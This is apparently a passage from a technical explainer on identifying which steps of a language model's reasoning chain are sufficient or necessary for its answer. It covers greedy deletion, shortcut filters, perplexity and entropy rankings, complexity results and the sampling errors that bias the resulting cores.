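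They then check whether the rest of the chain is still sufficient and discard the chain if it is not.

In the original five-step chain for the bike problem, step 4, "w = 25", is a shortcut under the first condition, since a model given only this line will almost certainly answer 25. Step 5, "Check: 16 × 25 = 400", is probably one too.

Whether the other steps remain depends on the model. If it can divide 400 by 16 without writing anything down, "500 − 100 = 400" and "16w = 400" may each be enough alone, which would make them shortcuts too. That would leave only the sum of the gifts, and if that is not enough for a correct answer, the whole chain is excluded.

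The chain could stay in the study if the model were less capable. Suppose the model makes five attempts with each set of steps. It never answers 25 from step 1 alone, but does so once from step 2 alone, twice from step 3 alone, twice from steps 1 and 2 together, and four times from all three. None of the three steps is then a shortcut, and together they are sufficient.

The last stage cuts the chain to its sufficient prefix, the shortest opening run of steps that passes both thresholds. For the less capable model, this prefix is steps 1 to 3, provided they are attainable enough. This stage would have removed step 5 even if it had not counted as a shortcut. Nikankin and colleagues want to discard text that comes after the model has reached its answer, such as a final check, because it is trivially removable. On HARP, a collection of competition problems, the prefix covered on average between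 34% and 64% of the steps, depending on the model. The rest was removed before the search for a core began, and the core sizes they report are percentages of the prefix.

The shortest prefix is also meant to contain a single path to the answer instead of several redundant ones, and it partly achieves this. Leaving attainability aside, the steps before its last step are insufficient. If adding steps never does harm, no smaller selection from those earlier steps is sufficient either, so every sufficient selection from the prefix includes the last step. The prefix therefore cannot contain two sufficient selections with no step in common, the situation in which every step has a leave-one-out necessity of zero. But two earlier steps can still duplicate each other.

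The cut-off point also depends on whether the model must answer at once. When Cheng and colleagues let the readers continue reasoning, 88% of their first correct answers on AIME came before the chain had stated the answer, compared with about 5% when they had to answer at once. A prefix can therefore be too short for an immediate answer but long enough for the model to solve the problem if it can keep reasoning.

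### What the filters leave

The filters remove more than half of the problems in HARP for every model. These are the counts for the largest and smallest of the five models that Nikankin and colleagues tested:

| Problems remaining | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5,280 | 4,886 |
| The model finished its chain | 4,726 | 2,752 |
| It mostly failed without a chain | 4,360 | 2,465 |
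| It was right with the chain | 3,578 | 2,169 |
| The chain was still sufficient without shortcuts | 2,430 | 726 |

The final row is 46% of the starting number for GPT-OSS-20B and 15% for the DeepSeek model. On MATH-500, between 114 and 235 of the 500 problems remained, depending on the model. The starting numbers for HARP differ because the smaller models did not receive the hardest problems. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the whole collection, which its main text gives as 4,780 problems, 500 fewer than the count for GPT-OSS-20B.

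The largest loss for the small DeepSeek model came from the 8,000-token limit per chain, which 2,134 chains exceeded, while the largest for GPT-OSS-20B came from the removal of shortcuts. About 68% of GPT-OSS-20B's correct chains were still sufficient afterwards, compared with 33% for the small DeepSeek model. Model size does not explain this gap, since the 7B and 14B versions of the DeepSeek model also kept only about a third. The chains may differ in style, with GPT-OSS-20B spreading the necessary information over more sentences, but the counts alone are not enough to establish this.

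The surviving chains are unusual in that the model can reliably answer from all the remaining steps together but not from any one of them alone. Apart from sampling error, every core must therefore contain at least two steps. This minimum results from how the chains were prepared, so it isn't evidence about how models reason. Chains that end in a calculation too heavy for the model to do in a forced answer also tend to drop out, because their answer becomes available only where the text states it. This seems to happen on AIME.

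There is a good case for removing statements of the answer, because they repeat a result that the chain has usually already derived, and attainability does not reliably keep them out of a longer selection. Pal and colleagues also have a separate language model delete explicit statements of the answer before they pass chains from one model to another.

The first of the three conditions goes much further, since it removes any step from which the model can finish unaided, even if the step never mentions the answer. In the bike problem, "16w = 400" leaves only a single division to do, and many readers would call it the most important line. If the model can do that division unaided, the condition treats the line as a shortcut and removes it before the search, so it can't be labelled important.

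The shortcut rule therefore partly determines the result, because it favours chains whose support is spread over several steps before the search looks for the steps that support the answer. Wang and Wei's multiple-choice tests removed 3–11% of the words with almost no loss, whereas up to two-thirds of the correct chains were lost on HARP. This difference probably arises both because open mathematics problems offer no options to choose from and because the shortcut rule deletes more than declarations. Running the same search on the same chains with only the explicit declarations removed would separate these two causes and show how far the size of a core depends on the rule.

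## Greedy deletion, step by step

Each step of a chain can be kept or deleted, so a chain of 50 steps has 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about 10¹⁵. Checking them all at a million tests per second would take about 36 years. Chains of this length are not unusual. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, the sufficient prefixes that Nikankin and colleagues search average roughly 47 steps. Greedy deletion avoids the full search by removing one step at a time and never restoring it. For 50 steps it needs at most 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 tests. The saving matters less for short chains such as those of Chowdhury and Manocha, which average about ten steps, because ten steps have only 1,024 subsets.

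### The procedure

In its general form, the procedure needs only a sufficiency test and an order in which to try the steps:

```
kept  = all steps of the chain
queue = the same steps, in the order in which to try them
fails = 0

while the queue is not empty and fails < length of the queue:
    take the first step s from the queue
    if kept without s is sufficient:
        delete s from kept
        fails = 0
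    else:
        put s back at the end of the queue
        fails = fails + 1

return kept
```

The loop ends when deletion has failed in a row for every step still in the queue. These steps are the core, which is irreducible, meaning that no single step can be removed from it.

The bike chain that states the 400 dollars twice can serve as an example again, now with the equation as a fourth step:

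- A: 50 + 35 + 15 = 100
- B: 500 − 100 = 400
- C: So he still needs 400 dollars.
- D: 16w = 400, where w is the number of weeks

Suppose that a selection must give the right answer in four of five attempts, and that the experimenter tries the steps in alphabetical order. With invented outcomes, the run might look like this:

| Test | Step to delete | Steps left | Correct answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
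| 1 | A | B, C, D | 5 of 5 | deleted |
| 2 | B | C, D | 4 of 5 | deleted |
| 3 | C | D | 2 of 5 | back in the queue |
| 4 | D | C | 1 of 5 | back in the queue |

The search stops after four of a possible ten tests, with C and D as the core. Greedy deletion tests C only after removing B, so it keeps C, whereas pruning by leave-one-out scores would remove both. If it had tested C before B, the core might have been B and D.

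Steps whose deletion fails are put back for retesting because they may become removable after other steps are deleted. A mistaken step can mislead the model until a later deletion removes it, and a deletion that fails on attainability may pass once a neighbouring sentence has also been deleted. If adding steps never did harm, a step that could not be deleted while the others were present could not be deleted later either, and a single pass of 50 tests would be enough.

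Because the model's answers are sampled, a selection of steps can pass or fail the test by chance. A selection from which the model is right 60% of the time still produces at least four correct answers out of five in about a third of tests. Each time a step returns to the queue, it could be deleted because of such a chance pass.

### Ordering the steps by influence

Nikankin and colleagues take the order in their main version from the model itself. They also add a first stage that discards many steps at once. Both stages use a matrix of influences, in which the influence of step i on a later step j is

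I(i, j) = ‖ ∂(sum of the probabilities of the tokens in j) / ∂(input embeddings of i) ‖.

Input embeddings are the lists of numbers through which tokens enter the network. The gradient measures how strongly the probabilities of step j's tokens would react to a tiny change in each of those numbers, and the norm combines these reactions into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares. One backward pass gives the influence of every earlier step on j, so a 50-step prefix takes about 50 passes. Deleting a step is a much larger change than the tiny ones a gradient describes, so the procedure uses the influences only to choose which deletions to try, and uses the sufficiency and attainability tests to decide whether to accept them.

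The first stage starts from the last step of the prefix, which is always kept. For each selected step, the software ranks the earlier steps by their influence on it and selects the strongest ones until they account for a set share of the total influence. It repeats this for each newly selected step, so a step with little direct influence on the end of the prefix can still be selected for its influence on another step. The share starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points at a time until the selection passes both thresholds. The software then deletes all the unselected steps.

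In the bike chain, suppose B accounts for 55% of the influence on D, C for 35% and A for 10%. At a share of 10%, B alone is enough. B's only predecessor is A, so the selection is A, B and D. If the model still answers correctly from these three steps and they are attainable enough, the first stage drops C and ends.

The second stage runs the queue procedure on the selected steps, from least to most influential. Nikankin and colleagues rank each step by its mean influence on all later steps, including those the first stage dropped, and do not recompute the ranking as the chain shrinks. If A ranks below B, the software tries deleting A first. This leaves B and D, which are sufficient. Deleting B as well would leave only D, which is not sufficient, so B stays and the core is B and D.

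The first stage also saves time. If it drops 15 of 50 steps, the second stage has 34 candidates, since the last step is exempt, and needs at most 595 tests. Without the first stage, there would be 49 candidates and up to 1,225 tests. Each test involves five sampled answers and a perplexity calculation.

In the published code, selecting a step also selects at least one predecessor, so the selection always reaches back to the first step of the prefix. The paper does not discuss this side effect. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's full chain for the bike problem, the first step merely repeats that Chandler wants a bike that costs 500 dollars, but the first stage cannot drop it.

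### Steps without a label

Nikankin and colleagues use the outcome to label steps for their classifiers. Steps dropped in the first stage are labelled removable, and steps in the core are labelled important. Steps dropped in the second stage get no label, even though the model answered correctly without them. In the example, C is removable, B and D are important, and A has no label. Across the five models and two problem collections, the average share of steps in a prefix left unlabelled ranges from 40% to 53%.

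Their reason is that importance is a matter of degree. They place the steps from the first stage at the low end, the core at the high end and the rest in between, and they want the clearest cases for training the classifiers. This is a sensible way to build training data, but the classifiers' accuracy then applies only to the two ends of the scale, not to the unlabelled steps.

It is less clear that the unlabelled steps lie in between. The first stage drops its steps as a group and tests only whether the model can do without all of them together. In the example, C belongs to that group because it had less influence on D than B did. Yet C states the same 400 dollars as B, and it was part of the core when the search ran in alphabetical order. So the label "removable" depends on the influence ranking as well as on deletion. A step dropped in the second stage may likewise be an exact substitute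 for one in the core.

### Rankings from another model and from chance

In a second version, Gemini-2.5-Pro replaces the influence matrix for both decisions. Given the problem and the prefix's numbered steps, it lists the steps that contribute neither directly nor indirectly to the answer. It then ranks the rest by importance, and the queue procedure runs on that ranking. Gemini receives only text, so this version tests whether a capable model can identify the important steps without access to the model that generated them. The calls cost about $50 in total.

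The influence-based first stage can raise its threshold when a selection fails, but Gemini's list has no threshold. Nikankin and colleagues do not describe what happens when Gemini discards a step that the model needs. If the search continues from an insufficient selection, almost every further deletion will also fail, leaving a "core" that is large but still insufficient.

The third version tries the steps in random order. It has no first stage, so every step except the last is a candidate and the search takes considerably longer. Nikankin and colleagues treat it as a baseline and attribute any advantage over it to better rankings. But the other two versions also have a first stage, which could explain part of the advantage.

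### Scoring the candidates again after each deletion

A ranking fixed at the start can become outdated, because deleting B makes C matter more than it did in the full chain. Chowdhury and Manocha therefore score the candidates again in every round. They try deleting each remaining step, rule out the deletions that break sufficiency, and choose the one that raises the loss least from the rest. The search ends when no single deletion is acceptable.

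They also use this loss for leave-one-out necessity. For models that return no probabilities, such as GPT-5, they rank the acceptable deletions by a verifier's score or a measure of confidence. Ranking them by whether the answer changes wouldn't work, because the answer stays the same after every acceptable deletion, so all the deletions would tie.

Rescoring every remaining step after each deletion takes many tests. If 27 of 50 steps remain at the end, this method requires 50 + 49 + … + 27 = 924 tests. The queue procedure could reach a core of the same size in 50 tests if all the deletable steps came first.

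Chowdhury and Manocha also tested a method that needs less compute. It calculates each step's leave-one-out necessity once, on the full chain, and deletes the lowest-scoring steps first. They compared both methods with random deletion on four sets of questions. The table shows how often the model still gave the same answer as with the full chain.

| Share of steps to delete | Random | One-shot ranking | Greedy, scored again each round |
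|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% | 77% | 84% |
| 50% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

In a separate comparison, the one-shot method took 1.4 times as many sufficiency checks as random deletion, and the greedy method took 5.8 times as many. Most of the improvement over random deletion comes from the first ranking, which adds relatively few checks. Scoring again adds seven to nine points, perhaps because a one-shot ranking puts duplicates such as B and C near the front together.

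The size of that advantage is uncertain because some chains in the last column lost fewer steps than the table suggests. When the greedy search stopped before deleting 40% or 50% of the steps, Chowdhury and Manocha used the selection it had reached. Their final cores omit 46% of the steps on average, so this probably happened often at the 50% level.

The greedy figures are also puzzlingly low. A search that accepts a deletion only if it preserves the answer should preserve the answer in 100% of cases. The figure was 84%, so the model's answer in the final measurement must have differed from its answer during the search in about one case in six. The paper does not explain the difference. One possible cause is run-to-run variation, since a search that runs many tests will accept some deletions that preserved the answer only by chance.

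### Deleting single tokens

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, apply greedy deletion to tokens instead of steps. In each round, their software tries removing each remaining token in turn and computes the probability the model assigns to what is left. It then deletes the token whose removal leaves the highest probability. The search stops when the chain has shrunk to a chosen fraction of its length, with no test for sufficiency. The order of deletion ranks the deleted tokens from least to most important.

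They define "how probable" in two ways. With Q for the question, K for the tokens still in the chain and A for the answer, the answer-only objective is

log P(A | Q, K),

and the joint objective is

log P(K, A | Q) = log P(K | Q) + log P(A | Q, K).

Under the answer-only objective, any token can be deleted as long as the answer stays probable. The joint objective adds the probability of the shortened chain itself, so it also favours text the model might have written. Nikankin and colleagues pair sufficiency with attainability for a similar reason, but their selections have to pass a threshold for each, whereas the joint objective lets a more probable chain make up for a less probable answer.

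Shortening a 250-token chain to 70% of its length takes 250 + 249 + … + 176 = 15,975 evaluations. Pruning 8,000 chains of about that length took around 20 hours on eight H100 processors. Singh and Hakkani-Tür therefore used chains of up to about 500 tokens from ordinary instruction-following models, rather than the far longer chains that reasoning models produce.

To test whether the pruned chains had kept what matters, they trained two weaker models on them. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B wrote the chains, and only chains with correct answers went into the training data. Before this training, Llama-2-7B, one of the weaker models, solved 25% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models that wrote the chains solved 82% and 91%.

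At equal length, students trained on greedily pruned chains did better than students trained on chains shortened in four other ways. One of these was TokenSkip, whose importance scores derive from labels by GPT-4. The others deleted tokens at random, deleted the most predictable tokens first, or deleted the tokens that received the least attention from later ones. Accuracy still fell steadily as more tokens were pruned. Training on pruned chains also shortened the students' own output, from an average of 189 tokens per GSM8K problem after training on full chains to 134 after training on chains cut to 70%.

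In an experiment on GSM8K, students did worse when the answer-only objective guided the pruning than when the joint objective did, and worse still when a weaker model did the pruning under the joint objective. Singh and Hakkani-Tür also had GPT-5 mini sort the tokens of 1,000 chains by function. The joint objective kept far more numbers and mathematical symbols than random deletion would have, and removed pronouns early. Pruning under the answer-only objective looked more like random deletion. This may be because the answer remains almost certain once a chain contains its result, whatever else is deleted, so the objective provides little basis for choosing between deletions.

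The students' results show that the pruned chains are good teaching material, but not directly that the model that wrote a chain needed the surviving tokens to reach its answer. A weak student may need things spelled out that a stronger model can work out without them. Singh and Hakkani-Tür do not present their rankings as causal explanations of the model's internal computation.

Their data also support rescoring candidates. They compared two predictions of which tokens would be deleted next, one based on scores from the full chain and one based on scores from a stage earlier. The more recent scores predicted the deletions better, especially at intermediate lengths. A token's importance thus depends on what remains around it, as with steps B and C.

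An approximation that takes less compute may be possible. A small network learned from 200 GSM8K chains to predict the likelihood that remains after each deletion. Its only input was attention patterns, the weights with which later tokens draw on earlier ones. On 1,000 other chains, its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true values.

### Perplexity as a signal

Other researchers choose deletions by perplexity, mostly to produce shorter training data. In *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cui, He and colleagues find in each round the step whose deletion leaves the lowest perplexity. For training data, they measure the perplexity of the remaining chain given the question, and stop when it exceeds a set multiple of its original value. This resembles attainability without a sufficiency test, so a chain can pass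 because it reads smoothly, even if it has lost a result needed for the answer.

To limit such damage, Cui and colleagues sometimes merge a step into its neighbour instead of deleting it. In their example, one line gives 40 − 4 = 36 students present, and the next gives 36 × 3/4 = 27. Without the first line, the 36 is unexplained, so the merged version reads (40 − 4) × 3/4 = 27. When deletion would leave the perplexity above a lower threshold, a language model writes a merged version, and the software keeps whichever version has the lower perplexity. The merged line is new text, so a chain that contains it is no longer a selection of the original steps and is not evidence that any of them was removable.

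They also use perplexity to shorten the worked examples in prompts. For simple linear equations, they cut the examples from seven steps to three. GPT-4o-mini then scored 97.0%, compared to 98.0% with all seven steps and 78.6% when the deletions were random. Llama-3-8B fell from 82% to 62%, barely above the 59% for random deletion. These results are for solutions given to the model, which may need different steps when it writes its own.

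Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMOPro*, measure the perplexity of the answer instead. Their score for a step is

log( PPL(answer, without the step) / PPL(answer, with the full chain) ).

If the answer has m tokens, this equals the rise in the answer's negative log-probability divided by m. That is the leave-one-out necessity Δ_t per answer token, so it also fails to show that a step's content is necessary when another step duplicates it.

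Xiao and colleagues reduce the risk by limiting which steps can be deleted. They use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to divide each chain into steps, then use the model and a list of typical phrases to sort the steps into four types. Verification, alternative methods and error correction can be deleted, but steps that advance the solution always stay. In the bike chain, the check 16 × 25 = 400 could be deleted but the sum of the gifts could not, even if the model could solve the problem without it. The method is deliberately cautious, so it cannot identify removable steps in the main calculation.

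They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on several versions of S1K, a set of 1,000 worked solutions, and tested it on AIME problems. It scored 42.1% when trained on the set they had pruned, 37.1% on the set pruned by the method of Cui and colleagues, and 37.9% on the unpruned set. Randomly deleting steps of the three permitted types gave 36.7%. The test has only 30 problems, with eight attempts at each, so a gap of five points equals one and a half problems. Their method also did better on two other tests, but by smaller margins. The pruned sets were only about 4% shorter than the original, so this comparison is weak evidence about which method would be safer for heavy deletion.

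### Entropy as a signal

Perplexity depends on how probable the tokens in the text were. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was before it wrote each one. If the model gives probability p(w) to each possible next token w, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(w) · log₂ p(w).

Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. In *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) add up the entropies of all the tokens in each step. They rank the steps once by these totals and replace a fixed share, starting with the lowest, with a marker for a skipped step. They don't test the chain after each replacement. When they removed a large share of the steps, using the marker worked better than plain deletion.

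On 50 mathematics problems, Li and colleagues could replace the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy without losing accuracy, whereas replacing the highest-entropy steps reduced accuracy immediately. The removed steps were mostly short, however. On MATH-500, dropping 80% of the steps from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's chains left accuracy at 88.2% but saved only 30% of the tokens. Short steps tend to score low because a step's entropy is the sum of its tokens' entropies. Li and colleagues recognise this bias and propose dividing by the number of tokens, but their description of the pruning procedure still refers to the sum. On the 2024 AIME problems, the same model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 56.7%, equivalent to two problems out of 30.

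The theoretical argument for entropy is that a predictable step adds little information. Li and colleagues prove that the information a step provides about the answer, given all the other steps, cannot exceed the step's entropy. If the model was certain to write "500 − 100 = 400" after the earlier text, that line adds no new information.

But a written step can also save computation. Each digit of a long multiplication may be almost certain given the digits already written, so the whole calculation has low entropy. A model that has to answer immediately may still fail without the calculation. The bound does not cover this case because it concerns what the remaining text determines, not what the model can immediately work out from it.

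The token experiments of Singh and Hakkani-Tür point to the same weakness. Deleting tokens from most to least predictable removed numbers and symbols early, and student models learned much less from heavily pruned chains. The students were weaker than the models used to measure predictability. Li and colleagues gave each shortened chain back to the model that had written the original, which was better able to fill the gaps. Even then, low entropy only suggests that a step can be removed, and confirming this still requires forcing an answer from the shortened chain.

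## What a greedy result guarantees and what it does not

If the sufficiency test never errs, deleting any single step from the core that a greedy search returns would lose the answer. This does not show that the core is the part of the chain the model needed, because a much smaller selection of steps may also be sufficient, and deleting steps in a different order may lead to a different core. When the test relies on sampled answers, even the single-step guarantee can fail.

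### The theorem and its proof

Chowdhury and Manocha prove that greedy deletion stops after a finite number of deletions and returns a selection of steps that is both sufficient and irreducible. The result holds for any fixed test, meaning one that always gives the same verdict on the same selection of steps. It requires that the full chain is sufficient and that the procedure deletes a step only if the remaining steps are still sufficient.

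The search starts from a sufficient selection, and every accepted deletion keeps it sufficient, so the final selection is sufficient too. Each deletion removes one step, so a search on a chain of T steps ends after at most T deletions. It stops only when it cannot delete any single remaining step without losing sufficiency.

The last part of the proof depends on the stopping rule. By the time the queue procedure stops, it has tried to delete each step in the queue from the final selection, not just from an earlier, longer one, and every attempt has failed. Nikankin and colleagues never try to delete the last step of the prefix, so for their cores the theorem covers every step except that one.

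### What a successful deletion certifies

Suppose an experimenter deletes k of T steps and the answer doesn't change. The remaining T − k steps are sufficient, so the smallest sufficient selection has at most T − k steps, and the removable share of the chain is at least k/T. For example, if the model still answers correctly without 23 of 50 steps, at least 46% of the chain is removable. These bounds hold whether the experimenter found the deletion by a lucky guess or a long search.

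A greedy result gives a lower bound on the removable share but no upper bound, because a step that the search could not delete might still be removable together with others. Chowdhury and Manocha define that share by the smallest sufficient selection but compute it from greedy cores, so their average of 46% is a lower bound on the quantity they define.

Even as a lower bound, the 46% average holds only for cases where the core still leads to the full-chain answer. In the final measurement, this happened in 86% of cases. When the core leads to a different answer, the result doesn't show that the omitted steps were removable. If these failed cores omitted about as many steps as the others, counting them as zero lowers the average to 0.86 × 46%, or about 40%.

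### Irreducible is not smallest

A smallest sufficient selection is always irreducible, because deleting a step from it without losing the answer would produce a smaller one. The reverse is not true. The following steps for the bike problem include the second calculation from the model's original chain, which splits the 25 weeks into 10 and 15:

- P: 500 − 100 = 400
- Q: After 10 weeks he has earned 160 dollars and still needs 240.
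- R: Another 15 weeks bring in 240 dollars.

Suppose the model can do one operation without writing anything down. It can get the answer from P by dividing 400 by 16, or from Q and R by adding 10 and 15. Given only Q or only R, it would need more than one operation, so it fails. The smallest core is P alone. But if the search deletes P first, it can then delete neither Q nor R, and it stops at two steps.

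Rescoring the candidates every round does not prevent this. If the addition is easier for the model than the division, deleting P raises the loss least, so the search deletes P first.

In longer chains the gap can be very large. One step of a 50-step chain might be sufficient alone, while the other 49 are sufficient only all together. A search that deletes that one step first can delete nothing else. It returns a core of 49 steps, having removed only 2% of the chain when it could have removed 98%. Nikankin and colleagues rule out this case by removing shortcut steps beforehand, but a search can still miss a sufficient pair by deleting one of its steps.

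### When an extra step does harm

With P, Q and R, adding a step to a sufficient selection never makes it insufficient. Mathematicians call this property monotonicity. A chain that considers a wrong idea and then rejects it may not have this property:

- X: 500 − 100 = 400, so he needs 400 dollars.
- Y: But maybe he can't spend the gifts, so he needs 500.
- Z: No, that can't be right.

The forced answers might look like this, again with invented results and a threshold of four correct answers in five:

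| Steps kept | Correct answers | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 5 of 5 | yes |
| X, Y | 2 of 5 | no |
| X, Z | 1 of 5 | no |
| Y, Z | 0 of 5 | no |
| X | 5 of 5 | yes |
| Y | 0 of 5 | no |
| Z | 0 of 5 | no |

Deleting Z leaves nothing in the text that rejects the 500 dollars, and deleting Y makes the rejection seem to refer to the 400. X alone is sufficient, but the search removes one step at a time, so it could reach X only through a pair of steps, and every pair fails. It therefore deletes nothing and returns all three steps as the core, including a digression the model did not need.

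*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with the same structure. A decision tree, which classifies an input by checking one feature at a time, takes three features that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 unless exactly two of them are 1. The task is to explain its output for the input (1, 1, 1). A set of features counts as sufficient if at least 5/8 of the inputs that match (1, 1, 1) on those features produce the same output.

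With all three features fixed, the share is 1. With none fixed, it is 5/8, because five of the eight possible inputs produce a 1. With any two fixed, two inputs are possible and one of them produces a 0, so the share is 1/2. The full and empty selections both pass, but deleting any one feature from the full selection makes it fail.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses a stricter standard than irreducibility. A selection is subset-minimal if removing any one or more of its elements leaves it insufficient. Under monotonicity, every greedy core meets this standard. Any smaller selection inside the core omits some step t, so it lies within the core minus t. The core minus t is insufficient, and under monotonicity so is every selection inside it. Without monotonicity this argument fails, as X, Y and Z show.

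Bassan and colleagues study features of a classifier's input rather than steps in a reasoning chain. Monotonicity can fail when they explain a single output and allow a margin of error, but it always holds when they average over all possible inputs. An experiment on one chain resembles the single-output case, and its steps can't be averaged across chains because step 7 of one chain has no counterpart in another.

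Some parts of Nikankin and colleagues' method reduce the problem. Their prefix stage would cut the chain after X, before the digression begins. Their first deletion stage drops many steps at once, so it can reach a sufficient selection even when the selections in between are insufficient. An experimenter could also finish a greedy search by trying to delete each run of neighbouring steps, and in the example one such deletion would remove Y and Z together. A core of ten steps contains only 45 runs of two or more.

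### How the order decides which steps are important

A chain can have many irreducible cores. If any five of ten steps are sufficient and no four are, the chain has 252 cores, all the same size, and each step belongs to exactly half of them. Bassan and colleagues prove a similar result for features: even in their averaged setting, some classifiers with n features have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n subset-minimal explanations.

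If an experimenter calls the steps in one core important, that label therefore depends partly on the order of deletion. P, Q and R have six possible orders. The two that begin with P leave Q and R as the core, and the other four leave only P. With a random order, P has a 2/3 probability of being labelled important, and Q and R each have a 1/3 probability, even though the chain and the model stay the same.

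The experimenter can measure how much the result depends on deletion order by repeating the search in several random orders and counting how often each step survives. Under monotonicity, a step that is necessary by the leave-one-out test survives every time, because every sufficient selection contains it. A step that survives only some of the time has a substitute elsewhere in the chain. Repeating the search takes several times as much computation, but the experimenter cannot tell these two kinds of step apart from the result of a single search.

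### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, developed a search that handles both problems better. They wanted to explain decisions by classifiers of text, images and DNA sequences. A classifier reaches a decision if its score is at or above a threshold, and to delete a feature they replace it with an average value. Their procedure works as follows:

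1. Delete the feature whose removal leaves the highest score. Repeat this until no features are left, even after the score has fallen below the threshold.
2. Starting from nothing, put the features back in reverse order, beginning with the last one deleted, until the score reaches the threshold. The restored features are the first sufficient input subset.
3. Set this subset aside and repeat the search on the other features. Stop when these no longer reach the threshold even all together.

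With the number of correct answers as the score, the procedure first deletes Z from X, Y and Z, because X and Y still give two correct answers. It then deletes Y and finally X. X is the first step added back, and it is sufficient alone. The procedure finds X because it keeps deleting steps after X and Y fail as a pair.

For P, Q and R, the procedure might delete P, then R, then Q. Restoring Q and R gives the first subset. Only P is left, and because it is sufficient, it becomes the second subset. The experimenter learns that the chain supports its answer in two separate ways, whereas a single greedy core would show only one.

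Carter and colleagues found a case where a subset of pixels lost sufficiency and regained it as it shrank, in a network that recognises handwritten digits. As they masked more pixels of a 9, the network's score fell below the threshold of 0.7 and later rose above it again. Stopping at the first fall would have left a larger subset than necessary. Continuing produced a smaller subset that was easier to interpret, and the network gave it a probability of 0.704.

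Each subset that the procedure returns is irreducible, even without monotonicity, because deleting any single feature drops the score below the threshold. The next smaller selection on the deletion path has the highest score that any single deletion can leave. That score must be below the threshold, or the restoring stage would have stopped there, so every other single deletion fails too. This argument requires rescoring the features in every round. When Carter and colleagues instead built subsets from fixed rankings, including one based on masking each feature alone, the subsets were significantly larger.

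The procedure also guarantees that the features outside the collection are insufficient even when combined. However, it can miss a smaller sufficient subset that its sequence of deletions does not reach. It can also miss alternatives that share a step, because the subsets it collects never overlap. In the earlier four-step bike chain, B and C both state the remaining 400 dollars, and the model needs one of them together with the equation in D. Once the procedure has set C and D aside, A and B are not enough for an answer, so B never appears in the collection, although it could replace C.

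The number of sufficient subsets varies with the input. One beer review contained three separate groups of words, each enough for a network to predict a positive aroma rating. Most of the DNA sequences contained only one sufficient subset. The first deletion pass always takes as many tests as greedy deletion's worst case, and finding each further subset requires another pass over the remaining steps.

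### Finding the smallest core

Many results in computer science show that finding the smallest sufficient selection of features is NP-hard. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size) unless P = NP, which most researchers do not believe.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) requires a sufficient set of features to fix the output whatever values the other features take. Finding the smallest such set is easy for a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, because one can rank the features by importance and take them from the top until the output is fixed. The problem is already NP-hard for decision trees. For networks with several layers, it belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder still, and even checking whether a given set is sufficient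 is hard.

Checking one selection in a deletion experiment takes little compute, because the experimenter only has to run the model. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) contains the closest formal counterpart, since it also considers selections in which every other feature takes a fixed baseline value. Finding the smallest sufficient selection of this kind is still NP-hard for a common type of neural network. It is also NP-hard to find one at most n^(1−ε) times as large as the smallest, for any ε above 0, where n is the number of features. Since no selection can be more than n times as large as the smallest, this excludes almost any useful guarantee.

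Greedy deletion quickly finds a subset-minimal set of features that fixes a decision tree's output with certainty. Arenas and colleagues show that if the user can choose a lower probability, finding a subset-minimal set is NP-hard, because monotonicity no longer holds. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that the smallest size is hard even to approximate in this setting. The proof assumes that the logic problem SAT has no algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

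These are worst-case results about classifiers, so they do not show that greedy cores of real chains are usually much too large. For short chains, an experimenter can check this by testing every subset. Chowdhury and Manocha do not report doing so, although their chains were short enough.

For longer chains, an exhaustive search can at least rule out very small cores. A prefix of 47 steps contains 1,081 pairs and 16,215 triples. If no selection of three or fewer steps, including the empty one, is sufficient, the smallest core has at least four steps.

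### Lucky passes

The theorem requires a test that always gives the same verdict, and a test based on sampled answers does not. Take Nikankin and colleagues' four-of-five rule, and suppose that the model is right 60% of the time from a certain selection, well below the intended 80%. The selection passes if exactly four answers are correct, which can happen in five ways, or if all five are:

5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.337.

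It therefore passes 34% of the time. A search tests many selections, which makes a mistake more likely. If it tests four selections of this kind, each fails with a probability of 0.663, and all four fail with a probability of 0.663⁴, or 0.193. At least one passes with a probability of 81%. The same calculation for other success rates gives:

| True success rate | Passes one test | At least one of four passes |
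|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9% | 31% |
| 50% | 19% | 56% |
| 60% | 34% | 81% |
| 80% | 74% | over 99% |

Chance errors in testing deletions tend to make the cores too small and less reliable than the threshold suggests. Greedy deletion never restores a step, so a deletion that passes by chance is permanent, whereas a step whose deletion fails by chance is tested again later.

The stopping rule adds to this bias, because one lucky pass is enough to keep the search going. Suppose ten steps remain, and deleting any one of them would reduce the model's success rate to 60%. The search should stop there, but each deletion fails its test with probability 0.663, so all ten fail with probability 0.663¹⁰, or 1.6%. The other 98% of the time, the search deletes at least one step too many. The attainability test may block some of these deletions, since it uses perplexity, which involves no sampling.

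Chance can also leave a removable step in the core, because a selection from which the model is right exactly 80% of the time fails one test in four. A core returned using sampled answers may therefore be insufficient, reducible or both.

The remedy for insufficient cores is to test the final core on fresh samples, which Nikankin and colleagues' published code does not do. Unlike new answers, the five answers that led to the last deletion are a biased measure of the core's reliability, since the search kept that core only because those answers were good.

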